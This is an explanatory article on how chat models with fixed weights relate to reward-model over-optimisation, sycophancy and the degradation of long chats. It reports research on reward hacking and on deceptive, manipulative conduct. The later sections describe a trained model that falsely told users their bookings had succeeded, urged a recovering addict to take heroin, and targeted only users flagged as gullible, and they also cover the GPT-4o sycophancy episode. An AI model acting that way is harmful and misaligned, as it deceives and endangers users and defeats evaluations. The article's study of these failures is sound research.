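# Frozen-weight chat models and optimisation during a conversation

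## What stays fixed and what changes when a chat model replies

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model trained to answer messages in a conversation. What it writes depends on its weights, the numbers inside it that are set by training, and its context, all the text it reads before producing the next word. During a conversation, the weights normally stay fixed while the context grows with every message.

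A chat model that gives balanced answers at the start of a long conversation may, fifty messages later, praise whatever the user proposes or drift away from its usual character. People often blame over-optimisation, which means optimising an imperfect score so hard that the score keeps rising while real quality falls. The idea comes from the study of training, where the score is used to change the model. Nobody is training the model during an ordinary chat, so it is unclear what, if anything, is being optimised and what is doing the optimising.

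### Weights, rewards and the freeze

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a model as layers of simple processing units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model to a use such as conversation, partly through reinforcement learning, which gives positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones.

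It is convenient to write θ for all the weights at once and to treat the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply in a given context: π_θ(reply | context). Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, write the standard aim of post-training as

max over θ of E[ r(x, y) ], with x ~ ρ and y ~ π_θ(· | x)

Here ρ is the distribution of prompts, x is one prompt, y is one reply drawn from the policy, r(x, y) is the reward for that reply, and E is the average. Training adjusts θ to maximise this average reward. In each step, an algorithm samples replies, scores them, and changes θ slightly so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The change persists in the model and can alter replies to prompts not used in that step.

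There is no formula for r in most conversation, so developers collect people's preferences between replies and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Its score serves as r. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this score a proxy, because even a well-trained reward model is at best correlated with how well the finished chatbot performs. Too much optimisation against the proxy makes the chatbot less useful. Researchers often plot this decline against KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. The reward model scores replies during training, but it does not run in a plain deployment, so the finished model's answers are not scored.

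"Frozen" refers to the stage when a chat model is in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Companies update their models, sometimes with feedback from users, by training a new version separately from live conversations and then releasing it. They freeze the weights partly because test results would lose their meaning if the weights changed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model's benchmark results, safety reviews, integration tests and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights. A few experimental systems do update their weights from use.

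Training new facts into a model's weights is also technically difficult. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on twenty invented facts, one after another, including one about a metal that melts when cooled. When they trained each fact as a single repeated statement, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts. Varying the wording of each fact raised this to only 46%. With a fact in its prompt, the original model correctly answered 91% of questions about it, compared with 4% without the fact, though these two figures used more lenient marking than the 1% and 46%. Text in the context can therefore change a model's answers a great deal without changing θ.

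### From transcript to reply

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user sends a message, the product assembles one long sequence of tokens. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, this sequence contains a hidden system message from the company, definitions of any tools the model may call, the application developer's instructions, and then the conversation history, including the results of earlier tool calls. The model processes the whole sequence and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the sequence. The process repeats until the reply is complete.

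The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps. With y_i for the i-th token and y_<i for the tokens before it,

π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y_1 | x) × π_θ(y_2 | x, y_1) × … = ∏ π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i)

so a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. Since the software usually draws tokens at random, the same transcript can yield different replies on different occasions, and each draw becomes part of what the model reads next. Two chats that open with the same message may part ways over one early word.

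Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) define notation for a conversation in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. At turn t, the model receives the history x_t, which contains every user message and reply so far, and samples a reply y_t from π_θ(· | x_t). The user answers with o_t. Appending y_t and o_t to x_t gives the next history, x_(t+1). In practice, a product may pass on only the most recent part of a long chat, or a summary of it, in which case the model receives less than the user can scroll back to.

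No other record of the conversation passes from one turn to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's programming interface for Claude as stateless, meaning that the programmer sends the full history with every request. (A trial feature stores the history for a few minutes so that the programmer doesn't have to resend it, but changes nothing else.) In the guide's example, a greeting on its own is 12 input tokens, and the follow-up request, which contains the greeting, Claude's answer and a new question, is 30. According to the guide, the programmer can also write the earlier "assistant" messages instead of using Claude's own. So a model that seems to be keeping up a friendship over twenty turns is computing its reply from the text of those turns, and forged text with the same tokens would have the same effect.

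Two features can look like exceptions. One is caching. To process a token, the model compares it with the tokens before it, using intermediate results known as keys and values. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* gives the example of "river" shifting the meaning of "bank" towards water. To avoid recomputing these results for a long transcript at every turn, providers store them for a while and compute only the new part. Stored results can be reused only if the beginning of the new request matches the old one exactly. If they expire, the model can compute them again from the same text with the same θ. Caching therefore only reduces the time and money needed to process the transcript.

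The other is memory. ChatGPT can appear to have learned a user's name when a new conversation begins because the product keeps information about the user in a separate database and inserts it into the prompt, out of the user's sight, as Riemer and Peter (2025) explain in *AI doesn't really 'learn'*. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* likewise compares the feature to custom instructions, with relevant information from old conversations going into new ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a later, more elaborate version, in which a background process reads many past chats and writes an up-to-date account of the user that supplies context to the next chat. Claude's memory is a set of written topics that the user can open, correct or delete, and Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains how to switch it off for one chat while leaving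 it on for the others. That would be hard to do if the memories were stored in θ, which serves every user at once.

When memory is switched on, a new conversation may begin with text distilled from months of old ones, so a habit that built up in one chat could in principle reach the next through those notes. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may also use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left on the setting that allows this. Those chats can then affect the weights of a later model, but not those of the model that is answering.

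### One set of weights, two answers

An invented example shows how much room this leaves for change. Suppose a user tells a model that a certain diet cures migraines. In a fresh chat the model has a 30% chance of agreeing. Another user makes the same claim, in the same words, after twenty warm turns in which the model has agreed with nearly everything, and this time the chance is 80%:

π_θ(agree | claim) = 0.30

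π_θ(agree | twenty turns + claim) = 0.80

The probability of "Agree" is the total probability of all replies that endorse the claim. θ is the same in both lines. If the second user deletes the twenty turns and asks again with memory off, the probability returns to 30%. Pasting those turns into a stranger's chat, under the same instructions, raises it to 80% in that chat. Everyone else who enters the claim in a new chat still gets 30%.

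A training step, by contrast, changes the weights. Suppose a grader rewards an agreeing reply and the algorithm moves the weights from θ to θ′. In a fresh chat with any user, π_θ′(agree | claim) might now be 0.31. This change is in the weights, so deleting a transcript would not undo it. Many such steps could raise the probability to 0.80.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that uses a temporary change in a model's behaviour to make a lasting change to its weights, θ. In one of their illustrations, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Once the complaint is in the context, the model assigns lower probability to the superfluous words, although θ has not changed. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that this kind of improvement disappears when the feedback leaves the context. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore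 add a gradient step, a small calculated change to θ that makes the model without the complaint behave more like the model with it. Applying this method to 14,000 logged conversations raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test from 83.9 to 85.0. They remark that companies typically discard such conversations instead of learning from them.

### Four meanings of "optimise"

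An observer who knows only that a chatbot's rate of agreement with the migraine claim has risen from 30% to 80% might conclude that something has optimised for agreement. That conclusion could mean any of four things.

It could mean that somebody rewarded agreement during training, an algorithm changed θ, and the fresh-chat figure itself is now 80%. The formula above uses this sense, as did the first research on over-optimisation of reward models.

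It could also mean selection. A product can draw several replies from the same frozen model, score each with a reward model and show the user only the highest-scoring one, a procedure called best-of-n. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) likens this to the search that a Go program carries out before it moves. Selection can make agreement more likely without changing θ or the transcript. If each draw has a 30% chance of agreeing and the reward model always scores agreeing replies highest, the chance that the user sees an agreeing reply is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, with four draws, and about 83% with five.

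A third meaning is improvement from feedback in the context. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) describes language models used in this way. The prompt contains a task and a record of earlier attempts with their results, and the model proposes a better attempt, whose result is added to the record, so progress accumulates in the text. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a related case in which a standing prompt was revised. One revision raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely by adopting the judge's favourite vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Wahi argues that optimisation can happen in weights, selection or text, and warns that a system can adapt without weight updates. An ordinary chat has no pass rate, only a user who is pleased or displeased,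 and it is disputed whether this is the same kind of feedback.

The last meaning is that training may have left the model with something that works like a goal, such as winning approval, and that the model picks replies because it expects them to serve that goal. This is a claim about what happens inside the model, so it could be true even if nothing scores the conversation. It also doesn't follow from the other three meanings. Wahi observes that an optimiser can exploit an evaluator's weakness without representing that weakness, by keeping whatever scores well.

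Much of the argument over long chats depends on which of these meanings a speaker has in mind. Frozen weights rule out training during the conversation, but the model may already have been over-trained on somebody's approval. Whether selection is at work depends on how the company built the product, which the company could disclose. The two remaining meanings are harder to settle, because the same 80% could come from a model that adjusts to its user's reactions, one that pursues approval, or one that merely continues a friendly transcript in a friendly way.

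## How a reward model is over-optimised

Developers can over-train a chat model on people's approval when they train it for its first release or for a later update. Most of what researchers know about over-optimisation comes from experiments on that training or on best-of-n selection.

### The training loop

Each step starts with a batch of prompts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version. The current model writes a group of replies to each prompt, and the reward model scores every reply. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score. If four replies score 2, 5, 3 and 6, the average is 4 and the differences are −2, +1, −1 and +2. The algorithm changes θ so that replies with a positive difference become more probable and those with a negative difference less probable.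 The changed model writes the next batch of replies.

Training uses only each reply's score relative to the others in its group. If the reward model slightly overrates replies that open with a compliment, those replies will tend to score above their group's average, and each training step will make them a little more common. Even a small error can have a large effect because training repeats this step hundreds of times.

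These pushes can eventually lead the model to write replies unlike any that the reward model saw in its own training. Its scores are probably least reliable there, which is the intuition behind several remedies that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lists. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Writing π_0 for that model and λ for the size of the penalty, the aim becomes

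max over θ of E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_0)

where the KL divergence is the average, over replies drawn from π_θ, of log( π_θ(y | x) / π_0(y | x) ). It is zero while the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as they part. A large λ keeps the model close to where it began. A small one gives the reward model a freer hand.

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised model earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what people wanted.

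### Gold and proxy scores

To observe this, researchers need to know the true quality of many replies, and human judgements are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of six billion parameters (weights), called the "gold" model, and treated its score as the truth. The researchers used the gold scores to pick the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and recorded the gold score as they went.

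At first both scores rose. After a certain point the proxy score went on rising while the gold score fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R for the gain in gold score, two simple formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves early on, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The researchers fitted both numbers separately for each method. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

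Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. The second has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus random noise, with gold scores and noise following bell curves of the same spread. Some replies would then get high proxy scores partly because noise happened to raise them. Each extra point of proxy score would add only half a point of true quality on average, but true quality would keep rising. For it to fall, the proxy must make another kind of error, such as rating a type of reply very highly when the gold model does not.

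They also found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because in their setting the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance.

The gold model is also only a stand-in for human labellers. In the 2023 conference version, Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can differ from what people really want. Their experiment leaves out this second source of error, so they regard their results as a lower bound on over-optimisation.

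Later work has found the same pattern in methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to such methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a simpler curve.

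Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidate replies per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The safe limit on K therefore rises very slowly with more data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6.

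### A worked example

For example, with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score under best-of-n is R = d(1 − 0.25d). It peaks at 1, when d = 2 and the KL divergence is 4.

The number of draws needed to get there follows from a formula that Gao and colleagues use, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. If all the model's possible replies are ranked by proxy score, with position u running from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, keeping the best of n draws multiplies the probability of a reply at position u by n·u^(n−1). The formula is the average logarithm of that factor over the replies that are kept.

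| Draws (n) | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few draws. Going from 16 draws to 148 adds only 0.10 to the true score, and by 10,000 draws the true score is lower than at 16. The reward model's score would still rise throughout the table, since the best of 10,000 replies scores at least as high as the best of any 16 among them.

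With the same two values, the reinforcement-learning formula peaks at d = e³, or about 20, which is a KL divergence of roughly 400. The values are invented, so the comparison is only illustrative, but its direction matches the experiments, in which reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

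### What the horizontal axis measures

The horizontal axis of these curves shows how much the model's replies have been optimised, not how long a chat has run. To find a point on the curve, a researcher gives the same prompts to the starting model and the optimised system and measures how far their replies differ. An ordinary chat has no optimised system to compare, and the frozen model's KL divergence from itself is zero for any given transcript.

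In the migraine example, if each answer is counted as either agreeing or not agreeing, the KL divergence between the fresh chat (30% agreement) and the long one (80%) is about 0.53. This distance is not in itself evidence of optimisation, though it can be mistaken for it. It compares one model's answers in two different contexts, and no score selected the second set of answers. Gao and colleagues make a related point about training, where a policy can move a long way in directions that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

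A long chat may still get steadily worse, and its quality may even rise and then fall as the number of messages grows. Calling that rise and fall over-optimisation would require showing that something in the conversation scores the replies and that they are increasingly optimised for that score.

### Over-optimisation with frozen weights

Every row of the best-of-n table has the same θ, so a frozen model can be part of a system that over-optimises. Two papers from 2025 examine how this happens.

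*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. Likewise, the highest-scoring reply among many is often one that the reward model has overrated, and more candidates mean more chances to find such a reply. The paper proves that, as the number of candidates n grows, the average true reward under best-of-n must follow one of four patterns. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls reward hacking inevitable, but the theorem allows for a reward model good enough that quality never falls.

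In their experiments, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one and used them to choose among up to 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell, while in others selection lowered it from the start. Stopping at the right number of replies avoids the decline, but finding that number requires a sample of true scores, which the reward model was meant to replace.

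Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can degrade once n passes a threshold. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers, accuracy first rose with more candidates and then fell, while the reward model's score stayed high. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues propose a remedy that also leaves the weights unchanged. It limits how strongly the selection rule can favour high-scoring replies, and with it performance does not decline as n grows.

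A system of this kind has to draw several replies to the same context, score each one and apply a rule for keeping one of them. In a plain chat, the model draws a single reply and sends it without scoring it. The user can do some of this by hand by pressing "regenerate" until they like a reply, which is best-of-n sampling with their approval as the score. Five attempts amount to a KL divergence of only 0.8, well short of the peak in the example above. Whether feedback written into the transcript can act as a scorer is a separate question.

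### How preference training amplifies agreement

Reward models can also favour agreement because the people who supplied the preferences did. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more sycophantic, by which they mean more likely to endorse a user's false belief. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training loop described above.)

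They start from the aim with the KL penalty. If training could reach any policy at all, the best one would be

π*(y | x) = π_0(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

Suppose that the migraine claim is false, that the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time, and that every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting reply. With λ = 1, the chance of agreement after training is 0.3e/(0.3e + 0.7), or about 54%. With a weaker penalty, it rises to 76% at λ = 0.5 and 96% at λ = 0.25. If corrections score one point more instead, training with λ = 1 lowers the chance of agreement to 14%, so the same loop can make a model more or less sycophantic depending on which replies score higher.

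Because real replies vary in score, training increases agreement exactly when the average of e^(r/λ) is higher among agreeing replies than among correcting ones. Under weak optimisation, this reduces to comparing the two groups' average rewards. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. The effect also depends on how evenly the model's replies were split between agreeing and correcting before training. If the model almost never agreed with the false claim, training has few agreeing replies to amplify.

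Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for best-of-n, where agreement grows with n if agreeing replies are over-represented among the highest-scored ones. To test how often this happens with real reward models, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had a model write 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting them for each question. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others. Instructing the model to agree or correct might have distorted the 30–40% figure, but the best-of-n test used freely sampled replies, and the gap in average scores still predicted whether agreement would rise or fall.

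On most of these prompts, the reward models scored truthful responses higher. Even so, the model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

This differs from the over-optimisation in the gold-and-proxy experiment, where the proxy was an imperfect copy of its labeller and more data made the copy better. If raters prefer agreement, even a perfect copy of their preferences will reward it. Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs during training, and the detector can have weaknesses that the model learns to exploit.

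They also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief are likely to prefer replies that agree with it. Thumbs-up ratings in a chat window come from the person who wrote the prompt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

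OpenAI trains such updates with a mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

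Before launch, automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the kind of approval it had just trained the model to win. Good ratings therefore could not reveal that this approval had become a poor guide.

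The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, which altered the context but left the new weights in place. On Monday it began bringing back the previous version and its weights, a process that took about 24 hours. Speed mattered because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

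Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes the episode partly to ordinary over-optimisation. He infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up ratings and that this model proved too easy to exploit. This is plausible, but confirming it would require measurements of true quality at successive stages of training, which OpenAI has not published. A mixture of rewards that was wrong from the start could have produced the same outcome. Either way, OpenAI describes a cause that lies mainly in training, since the sycophancy appeared with a new set of weights and OpenAI dealt with it by restoring an earlier set. OpenAI mentions one influence from the context, users' stored memories, which sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

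### Training on whole conversations

The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. This suggests multi-turn training as a remedy. In the usual single-turn loop, the model writes one reply to a fixed history and receives a reward for that reply alone, so the reward doesn't penalise a reply that pleases now but causes trouble five messages later. In multi-turn training, the model holds a conversation of several turns, usually with another AI system playing the user, and the reward depends on all its replies.

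Much then depends on how realistic the simulated user is. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant in conversations of up to five exchanges, with AI judges scoring each conversation as a whole. One copy was trained with a language model instructed to play a user. Its reward rose during training, but when 283 people compared assistants, they preferred it to the untrained original only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. Another copy was trained with a simulator that had itself been trained on real users' messages, and people preferred that copy to the original 58.1% of the time. Suh and colleagues attribute the first result to unrealistic simulated users, which tend to be cooperative and predictable, so the assistant learned to do well with a kind of user who is rare in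 practice.

Baldo and colleagues tested whether multi-turn training prevents reward hacking. Their model acted as a counsellor, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In single-turn training, the reward rose throughout, but the model's score on MindEval, a separate test of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on fiction, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic". The researchers then added about 15,000 comparisons to the reward model's training data, targeting the habits the counsellor had exploited, and restarted training. The MindEval score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploited habits were new.

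Multi-turn training had much the same outcome. The MindEval score improved and then declined as the reward kept climbing, and some of the old habits returned, such as asking several questions in one message. Each practice conversation contained up to four of the counsellor's replies, with a simulated patient answering in between, and the reward was the average of the scores for those replies. There was some reason to expect better, because the reward model's input now included the counsellor's earlier replies, so it might have given a lower score to the third "Okay" in a row.

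The reward was an average of scores for individual replies, so the experiment does not rule out that a reward model that judges whole conversations would do better. The practice conversations were also limited to four replies, which is shorter than the chats people complain about. But this limit stayed the same throughout training, so the decline in quality came from more training, not from longer conversations.

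## The view that long chats only reveal trained dispositions

A released model is no longer being trained, so only the conversation grows during a long chat. One view holds that this is enough to explain what goes wrong. On this view, the model's weights already disposed it to respond to the history at turn 200 as it does, and the long chat only produced that history.

### The argument in steps

1. Over-optimisation needs a score, something that changes in response to the score, and many repetitions of that change.
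2. In a plain chat, the product computes no score for the replies and the weights θ do not change.
3. The conversation therefore cannot over-optimise the model. If training went too far, it had gone just as far at turn 1 as at turn 200.
4. The model draws each reply from π_θ(· | x_t), where x_t is the history so far. With θ constant, the replies at turn 200 can differ from those at turn 1 only because the history differs or because the random draw came out differently.
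5. Training leaves behind, in effect, a table of reply probabilities for every possible history. A bad reply at turn 200 shows what was already in the table for that history.

A disposition can exist without being displayed, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. In the migraine example, the frozen weights θ determine both the 30% chance of agreement in a fresh chat and the 80% chance after twenty warm turns, so both were fixed before either user typed anything.

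Step 2 fails for a product that uses best-of-n, so the argument applies only to plain chats. It also doesn't rule out over-optimisation during training. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 may well have been over-optimised in this way, in which case the effect was present from its first message to each user.

### Reward as a shaper of behaviour

People sometimes say that a flattering chatbot is chasing reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this misdescribes what reward does. In a simple version of the training loop, each sampled reply y changes the weights by

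change in θ = η · (r − r̄) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

where η is a small step size, r is the reply's reward and r̄ is the average reward of its group. The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more probable. The reward sets only how far the weights move and whether they move towards that reply or away from it. It is not part of x, so the model never reads it. Once training ends, nobody applies the formula any more, and the only trace of all those rewards is θ.

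Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and he suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's pleasant associations. His example is an AI that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to deliver reward. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the rubbish going in the bin. The AI may later work out that the button delivers reward, but the strengthened computations are about rubbish, not reward, so it has no particular reason to press the button itself.

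Turner disputes the common reply that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce a system that wants reward. Turner argues that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that care only about that. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that went along with reward in training. If an agent earns reward by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

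This account can easily explain why a chat model flatters users even when no one is rating its replies. Training strengthened flattering replies in certain kinds of context, and the same weights still produce them in similar contexts.

The account has limits that matter for chat models. Turner later restricted it to policy-gradient methods, which include the formula above. He grants that reward can become a goal. He thinks this happens most directly when an agent already makes some decisions with reward in mind and training strengthens that tendency. He also says he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Chat models are trained this way, and their pretraining text contains a great deal about graders, ratings and rewards. Turner defended his position again in 2025, after newer evidence had accumulated.

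### Why a flaw can appear only in long chats

Training can set the disposition without removing the fault, partly because its objective is an average over the prompts in ρ, so each kind of context counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose that one training prompt in 10,000 has a history of more than a hundred turns. A change to θ that reduces reward by a full point on those prompts lowers the average by only 0.0001. The change would still raise the average overall if it increased reward on all the other prompts by slightly more than 0.0001. If no such histories occur in training, nothing there corrects the model's behaviour on them, and the model extrapolates from shorter ones.

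Public data suggest that long chats are rare in training. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared two large open collections of example conversations that developers use to teach models to answer. In Tulu, 95% of the roughly 940,000 examples are single exchanges. In SmolTalk, 70% of the roughly 1.1 million examples have several turns, but the multi-turn maths and coding examples come mostly from a source with three-turn conversations. Leading companies keep their training data private, so their share of long chats could be larger.

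In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) measured how earlier turns affect the quality of a model's answers. They took requests that made sense on their own and added related exchanges before them, creating conversations of up to eight user messages. An AI judge then compared each model's answer at the end of the conversation with the same model's answer to the request alone. If the extra turns had no effect, the answer given in the conversation would win about half of these comparisons. It won 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 42.0% for GPT-4.1, although one small model, Qwen 3 8B, did slightly better with the extra turns.

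The researchers then further trained Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Its win rate rose from 30.1% to 42.9%. In a separate comparison against a fixed set of reference answers, multi-turn training also flattened the decline from one turn to the next. The test conversations were the same before and after, so the improvement came from the change in θ, as the disposition view would predict. However, these conversations ran to fewer than 5,000 tokens and the judge rated general quality, so extending the result to flattery at turn 200 is an extrapolation.

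*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a much longer conversation. A researcher played a vulnerable user who gradually became convinced that reality is a simulation, and recorded 116 turns with a version of GPT-5. The team then sent five other models a worrying message from the user, preceded by none of this transcript, the first 50 turns or all of it. With more of the transcript, GPT-4o's replies became more dangerous, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did more to question the delusion and direct the user to help. Because all five models received the same text, something about each model's training, and not the conversation's length alone, must explain the direction in which its replies changed.

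### A model that treats two users differently

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) shows how training can give a chatbot, before a conversation starts, a disposition to find and exploit an individual user's weak spot. Someone reading a transcript of such a conversation may think a fixed disposition is too static to explain it, because the chatbot appears to adapt to the person.

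The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training, and trained it in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, and began the next round with the new weights. The conversations covered four settings: therapy-like talk, booking travel and restaurants, advice on risky decisions, and political questions.

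When all the simulated users gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and it encouraged a chef recovering from addiction to take "a small hit" of heroin before a critic's visit. In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and the rest preferred sound advice. A note in the context, presented as the assistant's memory of the user, contained clues to which kind of user was writing. The model learned to behave badly only with the 2%.

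In two conversations, a user called Mateo sends the same message, saying that he has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and asking for help with his anger. When the memory note describes him as independent, the trained model praises his courage in admitting the problem and offers to explore its causes. When the note describes him as gullible, the model blames his staff and family for being weak and urges him to assert his dominance. The weights are the same in both chats. Training across many simulated users had already given the model a conditional rule, which the note triggered, but someone who saw only the second chat might think the model was working out how to exploit Mateo as they talked.

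Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity can miss such a rule. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original on these tests because they did not contain the cue. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Removing conversations that another AI judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them.

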